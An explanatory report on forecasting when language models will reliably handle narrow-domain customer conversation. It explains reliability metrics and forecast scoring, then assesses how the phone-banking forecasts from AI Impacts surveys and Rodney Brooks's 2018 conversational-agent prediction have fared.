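# Forecasting when language models will reliably handle a narrow domain in natural conversation, and how expert bets have fared

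## What counts as reliable conversation in a narrow domain, and how a forecast of it is scored

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets it carry on a conversation. Companies connect these models to phone lines, chat windows and customer records to do a clerk's work, such as rebooking a flight, taking a food order or telling a caller their account balance. The milestone considered here is a system that talks naturally with ordinary people about one kind of business and almost never gets it wrong. Researchers, engineers and writers on AI have predicted when this milestone, or something close to it, would be reached, in surveys, published lists of predictions and bets for money. Whether a forecast came true depends a good deal on what its author meant by "naturally", "one kind of business" and "almost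 never".

### The parts of the milestone

A narrow domain is one kind of business with a known set of requests and rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, which are language models that can operate software tools as well as talk, in two small domains built from scratch. One is an online shop with a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, 15 tools for reading or changing the database, and a written policy. The agent may cancel a pending order or modify it only once, return or exchange a delivered order, change an address, or give information.

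Natural conversation means that the customer speaks or types freely, without menus or set phrases, and may interrupt, digress or change their mind. Test builders have had to translate this into specific behaviours. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), a test for voice agents that can listen while they speak, a simulated customer adds a request halfway through, withdraws one, changes which should come first, or interrupts an announcement and later wants to hear the rest. *τ-Voice* (2026) adds accents and background noise, and shows how sound alone can make a call fail. In its example, the agent mishears the customer's name, the identity check fails, and the agent then has to get the spelling right through the same noise. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) give each caller two to four requests. Some callers are also bad-tempered, and some have a television playing in the room.

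Reliability here means how consistently a system gets the right result over repeated attempts and with different customers, which is different from its average success rate. Engineers often use the word more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes robustness, predictability and safety as well as consistency.

A pharmacy's refill line can have two of these properties and lack the third. The older kind is a phone tree, a recorded menu that asks callers to press 1 for refills and then key in a prescription number. It stays within its domain and rarely files the wrong refill, but it can't hold a conversation. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) describes the replacement that Amazon's cloud division sells to clinics, an agent that handles interruptions, moves from a refill to an appointment within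 one call, gives no clinical advice and passes urgent calls to staff.

Suppose a pharmacy installs such a system to answer its phone. A caller asks for "the one I take in the mornings, bu-something, no, wait, is the other one ready?" and the agent follows without trouble. But on one call in thirty it refills buspirone, an anxiety drug, when the caller wanted bupropion, an antidepressant. The agent handles natural conversation in a narrow domain, but this error rate makes it unreliable. People confuse the two drugs too, so the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2023) recommends printing their names as busPIRone and buPROPion, though the capitals don't help on a phone call.

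Now suppose the pharmacy fixes the mix-ups, and a caller asks how to make up for a missed dose. If the agent answers, it has left its domain, however good its record on refills. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), on virtual assistants, notes that out-of-bounds requests are often harder to recognise when they are close to the permitted ones than when they are about something else. A question about the pills a caller has just ordered, for example, is easier to mistake for part of the agent's job than a question about the weather.

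### Average success and pass^k

The average success rate is the share of attempts that end in the right result. Someone has to establish what the right result was, and the customer often can't. Meyer and colleagues point out that a caller who hears "your payment is recorded" can't see whether the agent recorded the right amount. Yao and colleagues compare the database at the end of the conversation with the one final state that the request and the policy allow, and check that the agent's replies contained the facts the customer needed. They acknowledge that an agent can still pass after processing a return that the customer never confirmed. *VAmoS Bench*, an earlier test by Meyer's team (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), grades the agent's words and recorded actions together, and includes some calls where the right result is a refusal.

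To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that a system succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks in the test. When k = 1, this is the average success rate. An older measure, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate ten solutions and keep the one that works, whereas a caller gets only one attempt.

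To estimate pass^k for a task, run the task n times and count the successes, c. Then

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. *AgentWorld* (2026) works the case of eight successes in ten runs, with k = 8. There are 45 ways to pick eight runs out of ten, and only one of them contains no failure, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* takes this to be the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which asks too much of ten runs. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8^8, about 17%. The formula does average out to 17% over many batches of ten, but a single batch can land a long way off: nine successes would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%.

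Two refill lines can have the same average success rate of 90% but different pass^8 scores. On the erratic line, every kind of request succeeds 90% of the time, so pass^8 is 0.9^8, about 43%. On the patchy line, 90% of the requests always succeed and 10% (say, prescriptions transferred from another pharmacy) always fail, so pass^8 is 90%. Mixtures fall in between. If half the requests always succeed and half succeed 80% of the time, the average is again 90% and pass^8 is about 58%.

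Readers can't calculate pass^k from a published average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the tester has to calculate it for each task and then average the results, since raising the pooled average to the power k generally gives a different number. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share a hidden condition, such as a drug database that is down all morning, good and bad results bunch together and pass^k is at least as high as the pooled average raised to the power k.

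The pharmacist would much prefer the patchy line because she can send transferred prescriptions straight to a person and trust the line with the rest, whereas she can't tell which of the erratic line's calls to check. But a high pass^k doesn't help the tenth of callers whom the patchy line always fails. It also doesn't measure the chance of serving several different customers in a row, which is 43% on either line for eight callers with requests drawn at random.

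### Unassisted completion

Companies seldom publish either figure. They tend to have the unassisted completion rate, which is the share of conversations finished without a human stepping in, whether or not the result was right. Call centres call this containment or automation, and definitions vary. USPS Office of Inspector General's *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021), on the US Postal Service's phone system, counts calls that the system did not transfer to an agent, so a caller who gives up and hangs up also counts. Meyer and colleagues' *VAmoS Bench* uses a much stronger word, referring to calls that the system "resolves" without a handoff.

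A case from Vermont shows that a completed call can still have the wrong result. In *A pharmacy chain in Vermont implemented AI for efficiency*, Alfred (2026) spoke to customers of Kinney Drugs, whose new AI assistant calls people about refills. One customer, Kathy Callaghan, said that the voice mumbled the drug's name and that she approved the orders because she assumed she had run out. She now has four bottles of something she takes twice a week. If no employee joined those calls, each counts as an unassisted completion.

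Transferring a call to a person is sometimes the right outcome, so it is a mistake to count every transfer as a failure. *From Transcripts to AI Agents* (2026) counts three things separately: calls the assistant can handle alone, answers that are factually correct, and calls it rightly hands to a person, which count as successes. Suppose that out of 100 refill calls, the agent finishes 85 alone, 80 of them correctly, and transfers 15, of which 12 needed a pharmacist. For these same calls, the unassisted completion rate is 85%, the share with the right result is 92%, and the share the agent got right alone is 80%.

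### Three hundred conversations without a failure

"Almost never gets it wrong" might mean a failure rate under 1%. Showing that takes more conversations than most people would guess. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n conversations in a row without a failure would be 0.99^n. For 95% confidence that chance has to drop below 5%, so that a system this bad would rarely get through by luck:

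$$0.99^n < 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails in at most 1% of conversations takes 299 test conversations with no failures, or 473 if one fails. A quick approximation is the "rule of three", which puts the upper 95% limit on an event's rate at roughly 3/n after n trials without the event. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that seeing none does not mean the drug has none. Fifty conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%, and supporting a claim of one failure in a thousand takes about 3,000.

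The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble the ones customers will actually have. Three hundred calls from ten colleagues in a quiet office don't meet those conditions. Neither do 300 runs of the same 20 scripts, because repeating a script provides no information about requests the scripts leave out. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the problem with simulated data in which 20 tasks are attempted 20 times each. If an analyst treats the 400 attempts as independent, the standard error of the average success rate (the usual measure of its uncertainty) is 2.5 percentage points. It rises to 7.3 points when the analyst accounts for there being only 20 tasks.

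### Demonstration and deployment

A demonstration shows that a system can work once or in a trial, while deployment means running it routinely for the public. In a demonstration, the developer usually chooses the callers, the requests and when to stop. A deployed pharmacy refill line has to handle anyone who calls, including people who are ill, driving or holding a crying child, and a mistake can give a patient the wrong pills.

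Researchers and businesses can also measure different things. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021) observes that most research systems have no staff to take over a call, so researchers cannot measure containment on them. A laboratory can grade every conversation against a known answer, while a business handling thousands of calls a week can grade only a sample that way.

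Deployment doesn't establish reliability either, as the Kinney customers found. A company may deploy a mediocre system because staff catch its mistakes or because the savings outweigh them, and it may hold back a good one for legal reasons. The domain can also change size after launch. Naji Shafi of Amazon's cloud division told Kayser that he advises health systems to "start narrow and prove it out" and then expand, so "the refill line works" may cover more tasks in December than it did in June.

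### Dates, scores and stakes

Forecasts of when something will happen are usually medians. A forecaster who gives the refill line a 10% chance of meeting the standard by 2027, 30% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 80% by 2035 has a median of 2030. This is a weaker claim than "it will happen in 2030", because she also sees a 50% chance that it won't have happened by then. For a group, the median is the middle answer. If five people say 2027, 2028, 2030, 2036 and 2060, their median is 2030, but the 2060 answer raises their mean to about 2036.

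Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast or bet came true. For the 100 calls above, the answer to "Will the refill line succeed on at least 90% of calls?" depends on how the criteria define success. The answer is yes if success means the right result, including proper transfers (92%), but no if it means completion without staff (85%). Good criteria also specify the deadline, the kind of callers, who checks the calls, and what happens if the company never releases its figures, because otherwise people who agree on the facts can still disagree about who won.

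The Brier score is a standard way to score forecasts stated as probabilities. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines it as the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to one event, which happens, and 70% to another, which doesn't. Her score is (0.1² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% both times.

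The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus defines the log score as the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and all others are negative. The same two forecasts, which gave 90% and 30% to what happened, score ln 0.9 = −0.11 and ln 0.3 = −1.20. Their average is −0.65, slightly better than the −0.69 for saying 50% both times.

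The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who gives 99% to an event that fails to happen gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log score of −4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log score drops to −6.9, and at 100% the log score is minus infinity. Both are proper scoring rules, which Rabanser and colleagues explain in a footnote as meaning that moving away from the true probability worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if she says 90% to sound decisive.

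A bet carries a probability too, hidden in the stakes. Someone who risks 10 to win 1 breaks even when the expected gain, p × 1, equals the expected loss, (1 − p) × 10. That gives

$$p = \frac{10}{10 + 1} \approx 0.91.$$

So risking 10 to win 1 makes sense only for a person who thinks their chance of winning is above 91%. If they think it is 95%, their expected profit is 0.45, and if they think it is 90%, they expect to lose 0.10. The person on the other side risks 1 to win 10 and needs only a 9% chance, so they may well take the bet while expecting to lose. At even stakes the break-even probability is 50%, so we learn little from an even-money bet about how sure either party was.

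Inferring beliefs from the stakes assumes that the bettors care about the money. People also bet for publicity, or to make an opponent commit to a date, and then the stakes are a poor guide to belief. Long bets also tie up money if both sides pay in at the start. Someone who puts in ten dollars for ten years to win one more earns just under 1% a year, so even a person quite certain of winning might do better with a savings account.

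## Phone banking: what machine-learning researchers predicted from 2016 onwards

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and four colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker. One was answering the phone for a bank, which is close to this report's milestone of reliably handling a narrow domain in natural conversation. Grace's team asked new groups of researchers about the same task in 2022 and 2023, so this forecast can be tracked over seven years.

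### One question, two ways of asking it

Grace ran the survey with John Salvatier at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the item's wording. The system must "provide phone banking services as well as human operators can", and do so "without annoying customers more than humans". The job "includes many one-off tasks", such as "helping to order a replacement bank card" and "clarifying how to use part of the bank website to a customer".

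The phone banking task involves natural conversation in a narrow domain, although the one-off tasks make the domain less narrow, since nobody can list them all in advance. The system is compared with bank staff, who also make mistakes, so it could pass and still get things wrong more often than "almost never". The survey asked when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in under a year if it wanted to, so the system doesn't have to be in use anywhere.

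The team invited 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. Each respondent saw only four of the 32 tasks, picked at random. The paper on the results, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), lists 31 answers for phone banking.

Those 31 people each got one of two versions of the question. In the "fixed-probabilities" framing, researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the "fixed-years" framing, they estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled opinion should give answers that fit the same probability curve in either framing.

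For phone banking, the median answers in the first framing were 3, 6 and 10 years, which put the even chance in 2022 and the 90% chance in 2026. The 2017 paper gives a later date because Grace's team combined the framings. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found that the average crossed 50% at 8.2 years, or late summer 2024. The extra two years could come from the averaging, from later answers in the second framing, or from both.

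The two framings contradict each other most clearly for shop assistants, who also spend their day talking to customers about one kind of business. In AI Impacts' figures, the median researcher naming years gave machines a 90% chance of being able to do the job within 20 years, while the median researcher naming probabilities gave them 60% for the same period. The answers differed in a similar way for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers naming years expected a 50% chance of reaching it within 40 years, while those naming probabilities gave 30% for the same period.

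The 2017 paper averages across framings because nobody knew which produces better forecasts. The effect of framing also varies by task. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a 2023 post from the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked ten of the narrow tasks and found that asking about fixed years produced later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two. In a blog post, Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent expected either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks within ten years, depending on the framing. She called the guesses "not super reliable" but thought them better than nothing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists framing effects among the standard weaknesses of expert surveys.

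### A date that kept its distance

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with 738 researchers, nearly all of them new to it. Scott Alexander (2023) compared the two rounds in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine *Asterisk*. The median forecast for phone banking was 2022 in the first round and 2027 in the second, so in the six years between them the expected wait had shortened from six years to five.

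Alexander compares this kind of slippage to Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of human-level AI always seem to land about 30 years after they are made. If the law held perfectly, a predicted date would slip by six years over a six-year period, whereas it wouldn't slip at all if researchers had learned nothing new and stood by their forecasts. The median slip across the 32 tasks was three years, so the phone banking forecast fit Platt's Law more closely than most.

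The third round, in October 2023, was much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 researchers at six publication venues instead of two, with around 250 estimates for each task. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the expected wait for phone banking was 1.23 years shorter than in 2022 (a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme answers). The two rounds were about fifteen months apart, so a drop of that size would mean that the predicted date had finally stayed about the same.

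The confidence interval is too wide to show whether the predicted date moved earlier. It runs from a wait 0.67 years longer to one 3.12 years shorter, so the date could have moved later by as much time as passed between the surveys, or almost two years earlier. The change in venues also altered the mix of respondents, which could produce a change as big as the one between the surveys. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues mostly gave similar answers, but on phone banking they differed by 1.3 years, the second-largest gap among the narrow tasks.

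With both framings combined, the 2023 forecast was for 2028 at the latest. A chart ordered by date places phone banking between building a website that takes payments and fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular purpose), both of which the researchers gave at least an even chance by 2028. The comparable date in 2016 was 2024. The forecast therefore moved about four years later between 2016 and 2023, and most or all of that shift happened before 2023.

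Grace's team has run a fourth round. In July 2025, she told a forum user who had asked about newer surveys that the team's 2024 results "should be out soon" (AlexChalk, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). The team's journal article, published in October 2025, covers only 2022 and 2023.

### How much the researchers disagreed

The 3, 6 and 10 years from 2016 describe how unsure a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed with each other. The survey split researchers evenly between the framings, so only about fifteen of the 31 would have named years for phone banking. With fifteen answers, a 95% confidence interval for the whole field's median runs from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest. Another fifteen people could easily have given a date a few years away from 2022, the one that later reviewers checked.

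In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw answers from 2023 and found very wide disagreement. The middle half of respondents put the chance that machines could replace shop assistants by 2043 anywhere from 30% to 90%, and the middle 70% ranged from 10% to 98%. For high-level machine intelligence, a respondent at the 15th percentile of timelines saw a 50% chance within 7 years, and one at the 85th saw the same chance within 50 years. Phone banking is a smaller step than either, so forecasts for it probably spanned fewer years, but the 2027 median doesn't indicate a consensus.

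Each survey round mostly reached different people, so a later date doesn't show that anybody changed their mind. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, tested whether individuals had changed their forecasts by contacting all 352 respondents from 2016 again in 2019, as part of a larger survey. They could match 49 people's answers across the two years. In 2016, those 49 predicted a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062. In 2019, they put that date at 2076, so their expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57.

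That is a bigger slip than Platt's Law would produce, but with only 49 people it wasn't statistically significant. Researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted for the first time gave 2060 for a slightly easier version of the milestone, almost the same as the 2058 the team got by reanalysing the full 2016 sample with the same method. The field hadn't become more pessimistic in general, either. The 2019 respondents expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 group had said 2059. The slip is weak evidence that individual researchers push back their dates for distant goals, and has little bearing on a task they expected within a decade.

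### Was the 2016 survey accurate, or lucky?

After ChatGPT surprised much of the world, Alexander checked how the 2016 forecasts had turned out. He compared the median dates with what had happened by 2023, and his first verdict was "just right". By his count, six milestones came earlier than the experts expected, and six, including phone banking, came later or were overdue. The dates in his table suggest seven or eight late ones, depending on whether half a year counts as late. Only one result fell outside the experts' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

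However, nine milestones arrived sooner than the new respondents in the 2022 survey predicted, eight of them outside the 90% range, and none arrived later. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the respondents expected that in 2027. Five more came with ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, though the respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

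Alexander thinks researchers without a worked-out model of progress choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as three for an easy task and five to ten for a medium one. If AI happens to master the medium tasks in 2022 and 2023, people who forecast this way in 2016 look prescient, while people who do so in 2022 look foolish. If he is right, the first survey was accurate largely because of when Grace happened to send it.

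Another reason to suspect luck is that a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on how the question was framed. One task was to sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups, which Alexander says AI achieved in 2021. Researchers who were asked to name a year put the even chance at about 2020, about a year early, while those who were asked for probabilities gave it 50% by 2026, five years late. In 2023, phone banking was overdue by the fixed-probabilities date of 2022 but not by the combined date of 2024.

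*Scoring forecasts* offers a more formal defence of the experts. Its author judged that ten of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, against about nine implied by the experts' answers, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Multiplying the experts' predicted waits by 1.2 worsened the score to 0.25, and dividing them by 1.2 worsened it to 0.24, so their dates did better than slightly later or earlier ones.

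These margins are small compared with the effect of the judgement calls behind them. The score was 0.19 until the author changed his mind about two milestones, StarCraft and explaining a computer's moves in games. He also ruled that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks, whereas Alexander counted that as achieved in 2023. Reversing that ruling alone would raise the experts' score to about 0.24.

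A simple comparison is harder on the experts. They expected about nine milestones out of 32, or 28%. A forecaster who gave every task that same 28%, with no idea which were easy and which were hard, would have scored

$$\tfrac{10}{32}(1-0.28)^2 + \tfrac{22}{32}(0.28)^2 \approx 0.216.$$

On this measure, the experts gained almost nothing by distinguishing between tasks. The author found that shuffling their dates randomly among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31, and he took this as a sign that they knew which areas would move fastest. But he shuffled only once, and a shuffled forecast is penalized for confidence about the wrong tasks, while a flat 28% forecast is not. His method of rounding each forecast down to the nearest stated probability may also hide some of the experts' skill.

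Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 group expected AI to manage the tasks and the actual order. So the objection is mostly right. The 2016 group had a fair idea of how many of these tasks AI would manage in six or seven years, but their record gives little reason to trust the date they predicted for any one task, including phone banking.

### Had it happened by the median date, or by late 2026?

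*Scoring forecasts* in February 2023 and Alexander a little later both judged that AI could not yet do phone banking as well as people. The researchers' 2022 date was too early, but how badly they missed depends on the scoring. *Scoring forecasts*, from Rethink Priorities, allowed a year for a lab to build a feasible system, so it scored the experts' forecast at five and a half years. They had given 10% at three years and 50% at six, which it rounded down to 10%. When phone banking didn't happen, that forecast earned an excellent Brier score of 0.01. Drawing a straight line between the two points gives a forecast of 43% and a score of 0.19.

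Both rulings came before most of the voice agents that now answer phones for businesses, so they are little help in judging late 2026. In 2017, Grace wrote that phone banking was already disappearing as a human job, so a bank's use of automation isn't enough to settle the question. That would take evidence that the machine does the job as well as the staff, and the wording doesn't define what that means.

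The item doesn't specify which operators the system must match, and a bank's most experienced employee sets a very different standard from a new hire on the night shift. It also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the operators' average performance or their reliability. A system might match the staff's overall success rate by handling balances and card orders perfectly while failing at the one-off problems that the item includes, such as stopping gym payments from the account of a caller's late mother. Some people also dislike talking to any machine, so a system could give the right answer every time and still annoy customers more than a person would.

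The figures a bank is likely to have don't resolve this. An unassisted completion rate doesn't measure whether the result was right. Complaint rates come closer to measuring annoyance, but they mislead when staff and machines take different kinds of calls. Suppose a bank's assistant handles only easy calls and draws one complaint per thousand. The staff take equal numbers of easy and hard calls, and draw 0.5 complaints per thousand on the easy ones and 5.5 on the hard ones. Their overall rate is three per thousand, so they look worse than the assistant even though their complaint rate on easy calls is half as high.

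A fair test would randomly assign similar callers to the assistant or a person and have someone grade both without knowing which was which, as far as the voices allow. It would include unusual requests as well as common ones. Even a poor result would not prove the forecast wrong, because the survey asked about feasibility, and a lab could argue that it would have done better than the bank's supplier if it had tried.

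Without a test like this, a judge in late 2026 could defend either ruling. The case for "yes" is stronger for routine calls than for one-off tasks, and stronger for what a leading lab could build than for the systems customers actually reach. The fixed-probabilities group was 90% confident that the milestone would be reached within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Their forecast scores 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no.

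## Rodney Brooks's 2018 prediction of a conversational agent

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018, he published a list of dated predictions on his blog and promised to score them every New Year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. None of the researchers who put a date on phone banking had to report later whether they had been right.

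One entry was for a conversational agent that carries "long term context" and does not "easily fall into recognizable and repeated patterns". Brooks expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and gave 2025 for deployed systems.

Brooks's prediction differs from the milestone of reliable conversation in a narrow domain because he didn't limit the agent to one kind of business or require it to get anything right. A pharmacy line could handle refills perfectly without remembering last month's call, because it can look up the customer's record. An agent with a good memory could still refill the wrong drug. The prediction is still relevant to how soon machines would converse naturally and how long a working system takes to reach the public.

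### Two years from the laboratory to the living room

Two years is a short gap by Brooks's standards. In the same table, he put a laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around an ordinary cluttered home no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. The conversational agent would be quicker because people already had Google Home and Amazon Echo speakers in their houses. Once somebody had built a better agent, it could go straight onto them, which Brooks called "a fast track". (A reader commented that his family had got a Google Home for Christmas and soon reached its limits. It couldn't send an email, for one.)

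This follows from the rule Brooks uses to estimate dates. He assumes a technology is a long way off if nobody has shown it in the laboratory, or even if prototypes exist but nothing more. If versions are already in wide use and the remaining work is mostly refinement, he thinks it may come fairly soon. So he considered electric cars easy, because carmakers had a century's experience with brakes, seats and windscreen wipers. He considered the hyperloop hard because nobody had run anything like it.

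Technology can spread slowly even when it is ready. Engineers had defined IPv6, a newer addressing system for the internet, by 1996, and Brooks admits that under his own rules he would have predicted universal use by about 2010. At the end of 2017, it carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the category.

Brooks gave the deployment date only as "2025", though he marked every other date in his AI table "no earlier than", "by" or "not in my lifetime". A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens early, so delays never count against a forecaster who expects slow progress. A bare "2025" can be wrong if deployment comes earlier or later, which makes this one of his riskier predictions.

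### Half right, then "too optimistic"

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reprints his January 2024 ruling on the prediction. He judged that half of it had happened because people could talk aloud to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, and it didn't fall into recognizable patterns. People who have read a lot of chatbot prose might dispute the claim about patterns, but Brooks hasn't retracted it. He judged that the other half hadn't happened because ChatGPT had "no updatable memory apart from its token buffer", and he added that long-term context might take a long time to arrive.

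Brooks did not change his ruling in January 2025. A year later he wrote "I was too optimistic", and speculated that the agent might have arrived on time, though less fluent, if language models had not come along. In mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* listed the prediction again without further comment.

The token buffer, which engineers usually call the context window, is all the text a language model uses to produce its next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. After the model produces each token, the software adds it to the buffer, and the process repeats. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and a conversation doesn't change them.

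Suppose a woman tells such a model on Monday that she has lost her job. The model can take this into account for the rest of that conversation. On Thursday she starts a new conversation to ask about a headache, and the model suggests asking her manager for a lighter week. A longer buffer would allow a longer conversation on Monday, but it wouldn't carry the information over to Thursday's.

Brooks therefore thinks language models need "a side mechanism beyond the token buffer". He suggests episodic memory, meaning a record of particular events, "and probably continuous model updating", so that experience would alter the model itself. His separate 2018 prediction of an AI system as capable as a mouse, which he dated no earlier than 2030, gives an idea of what he has in mind. That system would have an "ongoing existence" in which no day repeats another.

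### What ChatGPT remembered in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT six weeks after Brooks's first ruling. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes how the feature saves notes for use in later conversations. If a user mentioned owning a coffee shop, for example, ChatGPT would use that in later chats. Both free and paying users had the feature by September 2024.

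On 10 April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past conversations. Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* reports that the update was for paying users and at first excluded the UK and the European Economic Area. It also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, looking forward to "ai systems that get to know you over your life". In June, free users got a lighter version, which OpenAI described as "short term continuity".

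The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that ChatGPT could now "behave as if it has recall over prior conversations". "As if" is fair, because software outside the model gathered information from old conversations and supplied it as context for the new one. The model's weights still didn't change when somebody talked to it.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, compares the saved notes of 2024 to a person who "took a few notes, but still forgot everything that wasn't written down". In 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through a user's past conversations and works out what is worth keeping, but it was never good enough to replace the notes. Stale information was a persistent problem. A user who had asked for a restaurant in Singapore might still get recommendations for Singapore after flying home. The 2026 version changes "you're going to Singapore in July" to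 "you went" once the trip is over.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's test scores:

| What OpenAI tested | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

OpenAI devised these tests, and the scores don't measure what share of ordinary conversations go wrong. But the 2025 version failed nearly half the tests of whether its information was still true, so its memory was unreliable.

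ChatGPT's memory improved in other ways soon after Brooks wrote "too optimistic". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* covers a January 2026 update that made it better at finding specific details in old conversations and added links to the conversations it had used. In September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced "dots", which are agents that keep working towards a user's goal between conversations. Since late October, some American subscribers have been able to text their dot, which has the same memory as in the app and sometimes texts first. Dots are closer to an "ongoing existence" than anything ChatGPT offered in January, but they came too late for a 2025 deadline.

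### Did the prediction come true on time?

There is a good case that it did. By the end of 2025, a paying user could mention something from a conversation in the spring, and ChatGPT had a way to find it. Brooks had already accepted that the half about repeated patterns was met. OpenAI went from a small trial in February 2024 to searching all past conversations in fourteen months, faster than the two years he had allowed. ChatGPT reached people mainly through phones and browsers instead of smart speakers, but his reasoning still held because they already owned the devices.

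Brooks wrote in January 2026 that we would "need to come up with" a side mechanism. ChatGPT's memory looks like one, since it is outside the model and draws on particular past conversations. Brooks doesn't mention it in his ruling, though it had been on sale since April 2025.

The first argument against is that the 2025 version did badly on OpenAI's own tests. Free users had only short-term continuity, and the model did not update from anyone's conversations as they happened. Brooks also wants an agent that "understands the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", and that knows what is likely to be the same tomorrow and what has changed since yesterday. An assistant that responds as if its user were still in Singapore, after the user has left, does not meet that requirement.

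But none of this was in the 2018 entry, where Brooks left "long term context" undefined. A reader remarked at the time that conversational systems seemed fine for a short while but lost coherence over longer periods, and neither the reader nor Brooks specified how long. If the phrase means following a single long conversation, ChatGPT could arguably do it in December 2022, which would make "no earlier than 2023" slightly too pessimistic. If it means remembering things from one conversation to the next over several months, deployment came in April 2025, on time. If it means keeping up with a person's life as it changes, the prediction failed.

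So two people could agree on everything ChatGPT did and still disagree about whether Brooks was early, on time or late. The agent had to meet both parts of the criterion, and Brooks accepts that it met one, so the verdict depends on what those three words mean. Memory across conversations seems the most natural reading, because "long term" suggests more than one conversation and the entry didn't require a model that retrains itself. On that reading, Brooks judged his prediction too harshly.

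A ruling of "too optimistic" supports Brooks's belief that nearly everything takes longer than people expect. He is also free to adjust his criteria. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that appear to have arrived but aren't what companies promised, such as driverless taxis with people helping remotely. In mid-2026 he relaxed one of his taxi predictions so that those cars would count. Outsiders have mostly judged the list as a whole favorably. Hiltzik (2024) concluded in the *Los Angeles Times* column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* that the predictions had "held up very well".

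### Four speeds

Brooks set out his general argument for long estimates on 1 August 2026 in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He argues that people wrongly assume that when one stage of a technology moves fast, the others will too.

Brooks thinks a new idea takes ten to twenty years, and often longer, to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Scientists published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, and today's language models descend from a 1960 version of that model.

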